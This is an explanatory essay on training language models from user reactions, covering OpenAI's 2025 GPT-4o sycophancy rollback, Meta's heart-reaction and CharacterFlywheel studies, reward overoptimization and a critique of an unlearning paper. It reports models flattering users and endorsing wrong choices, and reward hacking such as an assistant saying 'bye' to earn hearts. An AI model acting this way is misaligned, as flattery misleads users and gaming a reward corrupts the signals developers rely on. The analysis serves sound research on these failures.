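According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. Users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below an answer. These reactions cost a developer almost nothing to collect, and they concern questions that people really wanted answered. But each reaction rates a single answer, and users get no instructions on what to reward. OpenAI and Meta have both trained models on such reactions and described what went wrong.

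### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

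OpenAI trained the April 2025 update to ChatGPT using broadly the same sequence of steps as InstructGPT, but by then the reward combined several signals, each with its own weight. These signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the primary signal itself stays the same. In an invented case, a user plans to quit a job and put all their savings into an untested idea:

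| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs have a weight of 0.3 | Total if thumbs have a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about the risk | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.50 |

With the smaller weight, training favors the warning, but with the larger one it favors the praise, even though the primary reward still ranks the warning first.

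It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for a version without the thumbs reward. In its first post, OpenAI more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

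The checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests of its behavior, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behavior with that of other users. The group seemed to like the new model, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

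The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, users' choices between two answers and how much they used the product. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will teach the model to flatter, and the flattery will then look like an improvement in a test based on such ratings.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

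OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first post, it had said it would change how it used feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Evidence that people reward agreement

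Researchers at Anthropic had already looked for a source of sycophancy in the comparisons used for RLHF. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe how the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict from those features which answer the worker had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. But each feature had a small effect, changing an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

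The same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that persuasively agreed with the misconception to answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These judges had no internet access, and they were not the users who supposedly held the belief. A user who does hold it may be even less willing to reward a correction.

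The effect of training a model on such a reward was less clear. Some kinds of sycophancy, such as praising a text more because the user liked it, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two other kinds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, because it often cannot separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training algorithm.

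Agreement can also be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They examined Anthropic's data and two other sets. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on two models' answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment has comparisons by annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. These figures give the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less:

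| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed equally with the user. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved it, which a developer would want a model to learn. Chatbot Arena is the most important exception for user reactions because its voters are real users judging answers to their own questions. They favored agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the voters' role may not fully explain the result.

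These differences count against the broader claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that training on positive preferences inevitably produces sycophancy, however much data a developer collects. More data of the same kind might preserve the problem. But the annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that did not endorse invalid moral claims, so changing who judges and what they are asked can change which answers are rewarded in training.

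Experiments on personal advice show why users may rate an answer highly even when it harms them. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) summarizes a study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng. The study tested 11 models on general requests for advice and on Reddit posts whose writers other readers had judged to be wrong. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. More than 2,400 participants then discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. They found the sycophantic one more trustworthy and became more convinced that they were right. They called both kinds objective equally often, which suggests that they did not notice the flattery.

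*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports results from two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people read about an invented conflict, and in the other they discussed one from their own lives. In both, they rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than those who had talked to the non-sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues had told the non-sycophantic model in those conversations to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so the live experiment compares agreement with opposition. A balanced adviser might have earned better ratings.

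### Meta's study of heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to earn more of these hearts. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

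The heart reward model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues trained it on a million messages, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, to predict whether a message would receive a heart. A random million would have contained about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten chatbot versions that Meta had not trained on hearts, the correlation between the model's average score and the change in how often users gave hearts was 0.95.

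Meta then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant. For each prompt the assistant wrote four answers, and training made it imitate the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The positive examples were therefore the assistant's own answers, chosen by a model that had learned from users' hearts. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers compared three weights for the heart reward and tested each version on at least a million real prompts:

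| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is statistically weak. It amounts to about 97 extra hearts in a million, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187. The interval assumes that prompts are independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 28% gain is much more certain.

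The helpfulness score fell by 0.07 points (4%) with the smaller weight and 0.25 points (16%) with the larger one. The point differences are more meaningful than the percentages because the zero point of such scores is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator would prefer the original assistant's answer about 52% of the time at the smaller weight and about 56% at the larger one.

Training on hearts mainly changed the assistant's tone. Its answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had already given hearts most often. The heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

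It had also learned to associate farewells with hearts. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, although saying "bye" did not make a conversation go well. The trained assistants said "bye" more often and asked only about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation with the assistant trained at the larger weight, a user typed gibberish several times, and the assistant said goodbye after each message.

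This is a common way for a reward model to fail. This one's predictions were accurate for ten chatbots that Meta had not trained on hearts, because those chatbots still mostly said farewell where it was appropriate. Once training rewarded farewells directly, they became a much worse sign of satisfaction.

### What a missing reaction means

In Meta's data, every message without a heart counted as a negative example. Such a message could have been a bad answer, a good answer to someone who never uses reactions, or a useful step in an unfinished conversation. Even if one kind of answer is ten times as likely as average to get a heart, 99% of such answers get none.

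A reward model can still learn from these labels, because what it learns is a frequency. Suppose that a kind of answer receives a heart with frequency q and the model predicts a probability p. Its average loss is:

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q. If users give hearts to 10 in 10,000 plain answers and 20 in 10,000 warm ones, nearly all the labels in both groups are negative, but with enough examples the model will still score the warm answers higher. Raising the share of positive examples to 10% raises the best predictions to about 10% and 18% but keeps their order.

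How often users react favorably depends on much besides the quality of an answer. Hearts are rare in the middle of a conversation, so a good clarifying question looks like a failure. Users also seldom react favorably to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes penalized such refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalty. More data would make these frequencies more precise, but not a better guide to quality.

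The researchers also tested whether a reward model needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, which hearts do not provide. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it good or bad according to whether it had won. A reward model trained on these separate answers predicted preferences only 3% less accurately than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. This supports training on single labels, as do the results with KTO. But a worker had read and rejected every answer labeled bad, so the test doesn't show how well a model learns when a negative label means only that nobody reacted.

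### CharacterFlywheel: annotators first, reactions second

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. Meta's aim was engagement, defined as how regularly and how much people used the characters.

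For each version, Meta took conversations with the previous one, removed private or unsafe material and gave a sample to annotators. The annotators chose the more engaging answers, marked needless refusals and repetitive phrases, and rewrote some poor answers. Meta used the comparisons to train a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which provided the main reward. It first trained the chat model to imitate a mix of data that included answers reward models had scored highly, then trained it briefly with DPO and finally with reinforcement learning. Although the characters had millions of users, paid annotators remained the main source of preferences, because Meta could control the quality of their data.

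The researchers tried five kinds of user signal as a supplement:

| Signal | Kept? |
|---|---|
| User continues the conversation within 10 minutes | Yes |
| Thumbs-up | Yes |
| Heart | No |
| Thumbs-down | No |
| Written feedback | No |

Nie and colleagues kept the first two signals because the models predicting them were the most reliable, and in a small study those models' scores agreed well with the annotators' reward model. They used these signals only to help select answers for the policy to imitate. They considered user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because a policy could exploit several biases in them.

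Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, which led the signal models to favor long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also came mostly at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The share of favorable reactions varied greatly by activity, so a model could predict reactions well by recognizing a romantic role-play, regardless of the answer's quality. Users' reactions to the latest message also depended on whether earlier messages had pleased or annoyed them.

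Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the share of the test's time periods in which a person engaged, averaged over everyone in the test. Depth is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at all. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the version they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the progress came from new features, such as letting characters produce images, which raised breadth.

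Version 12 was the exception, with breadth up just 0.05% and depth down 2.9%. Breadth hardly changed, so the drop in depth isn't explained by new casual users, who can lower depth because it counts only people who engage. The reward model had predicted a clear success on prompts from user traffic, where it scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. Most successful versions had managed 50% to 65%. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, version 12's figure was only 43.7%.

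Nie and colleagues concluded that training had gone too far against the reward model. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60%, with 65% as the limit. Above that limit, a higher win rate, usually a good sign, becomes a reason to distrust the model. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this and improved engagement again. The limit is a rule of thumb based largely on a single failure, and a different product might need a different one.

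At least one odd habit had a source other than the reward. Versions 11 and 12 used far more emojis than earlier ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. The policy was apparently copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so Meta began cleaning the prompts as well.

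### Overoptimization as measured

With version 12, the reward model's scores kept rising while real quality fell, a problem called overoptimization. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of thousands of answers, and asking people to judge that many is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which it called the gold reward model, in place of people. The gold model labeled comparisons, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the smaller models and could check any answer with the gold model.

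The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which measures how far the policy has moved. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed:

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the gains fade as the policy moves away. Both depend on the setup. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the curve looks like this:

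| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 144 | 12 | 0.07 |

Answer quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. Further training makes the answers worse, and by a divergence of 144 nearly all the improvement is gone. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d at large distances, so a developer who looks only at that score sees steady progress.

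Random error in the reward model explains part of the gap. An answer may score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and choosing high scores selects for both. If quality and error are independent, vary equally and follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings on average only half a point of real quality. This kind of error only slows improvement, so a fall in quality must have another cause, such as a feature that stops indicating quality once the policy overuses it, as farewells did at Meta.

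More comparisons and larger reward models led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted preferences barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods have the same problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. The same curve fits their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

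The gain from more data is surprisingly small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√(min{ln M, K})

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is much smaller than ln M, the policy misses some of the available improvement. If K is much larger, the policy risks overoptimization. The best K therefore grows only with ln M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the achievable improvement by about 41%.

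This is because comparisons help the policy choose the best from a collection of answers. If the answers' quality follows a bell curve, the best of a million is only somewhat better than the best of a thousand. The proof relies on that simplified picture, but Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fit very well for three sizes of reward model. Their law covers comparisons labeled by the preferences the developer wants to satisfy, so it does not apply to biased user reactions.

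Version 12 fits this account. Training had moved it to answers for which the reward model's scores were unreliable. Meta had no gold reward model with which to detect this, but the win rate on internal conversations indicated a problem, and the A/B test confirmed it.

Reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 61% of annotators' choices in that month's batch of live chats, but only 50% to 51% in the next three batches, about the same as guessing. Nie and colleagues suspect that live conversations change more from batch to batch than recorded ones do. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones improved engagement depth by 10.6%.

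Meta used user signals to choose the best of several answers, which limits how far each signal can push the model. Choosing the best of n answers shifts the output from the model's usual distribution by a KL divergence of only ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for four answers and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because every step starts from an already changed policy. But selection is safer only if developers don't repeat it too often. Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions also learned by imitating the best of four answers, but over roughly 10,000 training steps, and it still picked up the habit of saying goodbye.

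### Whose preferences reactions record

A heart reward reflects the preferences of the people who give hearts, in the situations where they give them. In Han and colleagues' data, hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who gets a useful spreadsheet formula and leaves without giving a heart contributes a negative example. People who react often also count more than those who rarely do, unless the developer limits each person's share of the data, as OpenAI did with customers' prompts for InstructGPT.

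Users also judge an answer within seconds, before they can know whether a business plan will fail or whether an apology would have saved a friendship. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other person in the conflict had no way to rate the advice. A thumbs-down may be easier to interpret, and OpenAI writes that it usually means something went wrong. But the absence of a thumbs-down is not evidence that the advice was sound, since participants in the *Science* study thought the sycophantic AI was just as objective as the non-sycophantic one.

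OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight addresses this, but such a signal is hard to build. Han and colleagues warn that it is much harder to predict from a model's answers whether users will return than whether they will give a heart. A return visit is also a doubtful measure of benefit, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the model that flattered them. Meta's engagement tests caught version 12 because people used it less, but a model that people used more because it told them they were right might well have passed.

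Paid annotators would not automatically solve this problem. Meta asked the annotators for CharacterFlywheel to choose the more engaging answer, so their comparisons also served the company's goal of greater use. But annotators can follow other instructions, check facts and judge a conflict in which they have no stake. A developer can ask them whether advice is fair to the person who isn't in the conversation, a question users don't answer when they click a button under a message.

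User reactions weaken Yao and colleagues' claim that positive examples are expensive. A heart or thumbs-up is a positive example, and it costs no more than the user reports that Yao and colleagues recommend as negative examples. But keeping such examples from doing damage costs money. Meta's heart study needed two other reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, and CharacterFlywheel used reactions only to supplement paid judgments. At OpenAI, adding free feedback appears to have weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

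## The 2023 experiment that compared unlearning with RLHF

Yao and colleagues at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, compared unlearning with RLHF. They released a first version of their paper in 2023 and presented the final one at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They conclude that unlearning stopped harmful answers better than RLHF did and took about 2% as long. But most of the sample answers they print from unlearned models of the size used in this comparison are blank, so the result is weak evidence about which method gives better answers.

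### The argument for starting with negative examples

Negative examples are easy to collect, partly because the model can generate them. A pretrained model without safety training readily gives harmful answers, so a program can send it provocative prompts and save what it produces. Gradient ascent on those answers then takes about as much compute as fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training on chosen examples.

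Yao and colleagues also consider gradient ascent more direct than RLHF. In their example, a user asks an unsafe model how to hurt people most efficiently, and its answer would probably begin with "Gun", "Poison" or "Fire". They argue that RLHF needs many rounds of good and bad examples to make such words less likely than helpful ones, while gradient ascent lowers the harmful words' probability immediately. This overstates the contrast, because PPO also does gradient ascent on answers that earn less than the value function predicted, and DPO does it on every rejected answer. Unlike gradient ascent alone, PPO and DPO also train the model toward other answers.

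Some researchers call gradient ascent coarse because moving a model away from one behavior can disturb others. Yao and colleagues reply that a large language model has enough capacity to absorb the disturbance. They also assume the developer has no second model to supply good answers, so they call harmless nonsense "the best we can do".

The researchers tried the same method on two other problems. They trained models on the first Harry Potter book and then applied unlearning. Afterward, 1% or less of prompts produced text similar to the book, and the models mostly repeated a single character instead. Unlearning also reduced false answers to misleading questions from about half to roughly one in ten. A repeated character is a poor answer to a person's question, though it may be an acceptable response to someone trying to copy a novel.

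### The three losses

Each training step combines three losses, with weights ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_forget − ε₂∇L_random − ε₃∇L_normal

- L_forget = ln π(harmful answer | harmful prompt)
- L_random = −average of ln π(random answer | harmful prompt)
- L_normal = KL(π_original ‖ π), measured on normal prompts

Lowering L_forget makes the harmful answer less likely, which is gradient ascent on the ordinary loss. Lowering L_random trains the model to respond to a harmful prompt with an answer to an unrelated question. L_normal is a KL term that penalizes the model for drifting from its original predictions on harmless questions. The method Yao and colleagues call plain gradient ascent omits L_random but keeps L_normal.

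The normal questions and the random answers both came from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that OpenAI had used on InstructGPT. ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), the code released with the paper, draws five random answers at a time from a list that includes the test's incorrect answers. It might therefore pair a question about theft with a false statement about astronomy.

The researchers included the KL term because making the model forget turned out to be easier than preserving everything else. In an early run with gradient ascent alone, the model stopped giving harmful answers after about 1,000 batches, but its other answers had also broken down. When the researchers asked which language all people in Europe speak, the model wrote "### Answer:" over and over.

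### Where the removed probability goes

A toy example shows why gradient ascent so easily produces blanks. Suppose that a model can respond to a harmful prompt in only three ways: with harmful advice, a refusal or a blank. Training acts directly on a score for each answer, as in the earlier example with tokens. A gradient ascent step of size 1 on the harmful advice changes the scores like this:

- The score of the harmful advice falls by 1 minus its probability.
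- The score of each other answer rises by that answer's own probability.

Repeating the step gives these results:

| Steps | Harmful advice | Refusal | Blank | Loss on the harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 51% | 9% | 40% | 0.7 |
| 6 | 3% | 4% | 93% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 11.5 |

The refusal becomes slightly more likely at first. But the blank started out more likely than the refusal, so its score rises faster at every step, and eventually the refusal loses probability to it. After ten steps, the refusal is about fifty times less likely than before training, although nobody marked it as bad. If the refusal had started out more likely than the blank, the blank would have lost probability to it instead.

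Training also has no natural end, so someone has to decide when to stop. The steps grow as the harmful advice becomes less likely, and by the end of the table each further step adds about 2 to the loss, which can rise without limit.

The loss is a poor guide to when to stop unlearning. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent on a real model, Yao and colleagues saw the loss on harmful answers pass 60, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. The model still gave harmful answers, because it had become extremely unlikely to repeat the exact answers in the forget set but could still write insults in other words. The researchers therefore recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has jumped.

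In practice, the researchers stopped after a fixed number of batches, 1,000 for OPT-1.3B. ByteDance's code also includes a loss cap of 100, but it never takes effect because the code compares it with the negative of the loss.

Training on the random answers shifts probability from the harmful answer to them. This also helps when a model is nearly certain of its harmful answer, since gradient ascent then starts with very small steps. But it doesn't create a stopping point, because training can always lower the total loss further by making the harmful answer less likely.

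### The comparison on OPT-1.3B

OPT-1.3B is an open model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Yao and colleagues trained it with the full RLHF sequence of supervised training, a reward model and PPO, using a dataset from Peking University called PKU-SafeRLHF. For unlearning, they took the answers labeled unsafe in the same dataset. They then tested every model on 200 prompts from the forget set, 200 similar prompts it had not seen and 200 normal questions:

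| Training | Harmful answers, forget-set prompts | Harmful answers, unseen prompts | Diversity | Score on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.787 | −3.60 |
| Fine-tuning on books | 34.5% | 34.5% | 0.582 | −5.26 |
| Supervised training only | 34% | 38% | 0.801 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 | −3.21 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.118 | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.832 | −2.98 |

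Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output, measured here on the forget-set prompts. The score on normal questions comes from a separate reward model, and higher is better.

Plain gradient ascent had the lowest harmful rates, but its diversity of 0.118 means the model mostly repeated itself. Adding the random answers raised both diversity and the harmful rates to about the levels of RLHF. The random answers may not explain the whole change, because that version also used a step size ten times smaller. With OPT-2.7B, a larger model in the same family, both versions used the same step size. Diversity was 0.206 for plain gradient ascent and 0.275 with random answers, so most of the output was still repetitive.

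Meaningless text can also score high on diversity. After plain gradient ascent, Meta's Llama 2 model had a diversity score of 0.953 on the forget-set prompts, higher than any other model, but the printed samples contain strings such as "textttextttextttex".

The scores on normal questions are similarly hard to interpret. The version with random answers outscored the original model, which Yao and colleagues attributed to chance in sampling the answers. When asked whether it was human, this version began, "Your father doesn't know about your first birthday". The original model replied mostly in capital letters. OPT-1.3B was poor at answering questions before any unlearning, so these results can't show how much unlearning would worsen a good assistant's answers.

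### How much 200 prompts can show

Out of 200 answers, a difference of one percentage point is two answers. The usual formula for a proportion (the Wilson interval) gives these ranges for the unseen prompts:

| Training | Harmful answers out of 200 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLHF | 15 | 7.5% | 4.6% to 12.0% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 14 | 7% | 4.2% to 11.4% |

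RLHF and gradient ascent with random answers differ by one harmful answer. Plain gradient ascent produced fewer harmful answers than RLHF, but if the two methods were equally likely to produce them, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 7% of such tests. On the forget-set prompts, where RLHF gave 8 harmful answers and plain gradient ascent gave 2, the figure is about 10%. Across both sets of prompts, the totals are 23 and 8, a gap that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Plain gradient ascent therefore probably did lower the measured rate of harmful answers more than RLHF did.

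These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but some were repeats. The seven unseen prompts that Yao and colleagues print for OPT-1.3B include the same question about stealing from a casino cashier twice. The intervals also leave out differences between training runs, because the paper gives only one result per method. In the NeurIPS checklist, the researchers answer that statistical tests would be too costly for experiments with language models. That is a fair reason not to repeat the RLHF training, but calculating an interval from existing results requires no new training.

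Yao and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that unlearning achieves "better alignment performance" than RLHF. In their conference slides they call the performance "comparable", as does ByteDance in its notes on the code. That description fits the harmful rates better.

### What counted as harmless

In the final paper's samples, the unlearned OPT models respond to most harmful prompts with "I can't assist it." In the main experiment, a separate program detected nonsense in the models' output and replaced it with that sentence. The 2023 version of the paper prints the original output. For plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, 13 of the 14 samples on harmful prompts are blank, and the remaining one names Poland as the country with the dumbest population.

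With random answers, 10 of the 14 samples are blank, two are single words and two are irrelevant sentences. This seems inconsistent with the reported diversity of 0.832, and Yao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

By Yao and colleagues' standard, all the blank answers counted as successes. Training that has nothing to do with safety also scores well by this standard. When they fine-tuned OPT-1.3B on BookCorpus, a collection of books, its harmful rate on unseen prompts fell from 53% to 34.5%, slightly below the 38% for supervised training on the safety dataset. The same training lowered OPT-2.7B's rate from 52.5% to 16%. The models had learned to write fiction. When asked whom to steal money from, one began, "ursula, the most powerful sorceress in the world". A fall in the harmful rate can therefore come partly from the model no longer responding to the question.

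An automated classifier decided which answers were harmful. Yao and colleagues cite *BeaverTails*, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), for both the classifier and the dataset. They expect the classifier to be accurate because it had learned from the same data as the forget set. It was probably familiar with this type of question, but it could also miss the kinds of harm that the dataset missed. RLHF trained on the same data, so the overlap doesn't clearly favor either method.

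Mistakes by the classifier are more likely to have hurt RLHF's results than unlearning's. A blank answer contains little that could be flagged, but a harmless answer about drugs or theft may be flagged because it shares words with harmful ones. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested a newer classifier from the same research group and found that it wrongly flagged 7.65% of harmless question-answer pairs. At that rate, a model that gave 200 harmless answers would appear to have given about 15 harmful ones, the same number as the RLHF model on unseen prompts. The older classifier may have made fewer such mistakes, as it flagged only 4% of the RLHF model's answers to forget-set prompts. Even so, RLHF and plain gradient ascent differed by just nine answers, so someone should have read the flagged answers.

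The creators of the dataset had a different goal. They write that an ideal assistant should understand a harmful question's context and guide the user in a better direction rather than decline to answer. Under their labelling, a risky question with a good answer can count as safe. Anthropic's researchers described a similar ideal, a "hostage negotiator". In the harmful rate, such an answer counts the same as a blank one. Later work on unlearning paid more attention to this problem. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call the usual evaluation of outputs inadequate and add measures of their diversity, meaning and correctness.

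### What the 2% compares

Yao and colleagues timed the methods on a single A100, an NVIDIA data-center chip. Their chart's scale goes up to eight hours, 2% of which is just under ten minutes. Much of this time saving is real, because unlearning, unlike PPO, trains on a fixed set of text.

The ratio also depends on how long each method ran. Unlearning used 1,000 batches of two harmful answers each. For RLHF, the researchers report "mostly default" settings but not the number of comparisons or training steps. They tuned the weights of the unlearning losses but don't describe a similar search for RLHF. A shorter RLHF run might have worked nearly as well, or a longer one might have worked better. The experiment also didn't include DPO, which had appeared earlier in 2023 and would have needed less compute than PPO.

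The small number of harmful answers that unlearning needed is more impressive than the time it took. A thousand batches of two can contain at most 2,000 harmful answers. ByteDance's code goes back to the start of the forget set whenever it runs out of normal questions, so with its default settings it uses at most about 570 different harmful answers. Labeling that many would cost less than $6,000 at the $1 to $10 per label given earlier for preferences.

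### Who wrote the answers

Yao and colleagues say the comparison puts unlearning at a disadvantage, because RLHF could use "expensively collected" positive examples written by people. The description of the dataset doesn't support this, since a model wrote the answers. For the first release, of about 30,000 pairs, Ji, Liu and colleagues took questions from an Anthropic collection of human attempts to provoke a model. They then had Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Meta's Llama, write several answers to each question. The answers in the 2024 version of PKU-SafeRLHF also come only from Llama-family models.

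More than 70 crowdworkers with at least a college-level education first marked each model-written answer as safe or unsafe across 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. RLHF needed the rankings, while unlearning needed only the safe and unsafe labels, so both methods relied on paid workers' judgments. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether user reports or automated red teaming could have supplied an equally good forget set for less money.

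The dataset offers some support for their view of negative examples. In the larger release, workers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Chance agreement would be close to 50% in both cases. A developer who only wants to know what to remove can therefore ask whether each answer is safe, which is an easier question and gets more consistent labels.

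Many of the preferred answers were probably unsafe. About 55% of the pairs in the larger release had the unsafe label, and when both answers to a question were unsafe, one had to rank higher. Annotators ranked helpfulness without considering safety. Ji, Liu and colleagues give the example of detailed instructions for making methamphetamine, which would count as very helpful and extremely harmful. Yao and colleagues don't say which ranking they used for RLHF. If they used the helpfulness ranking, they rewarded the model for some of the behavior the test penalized.

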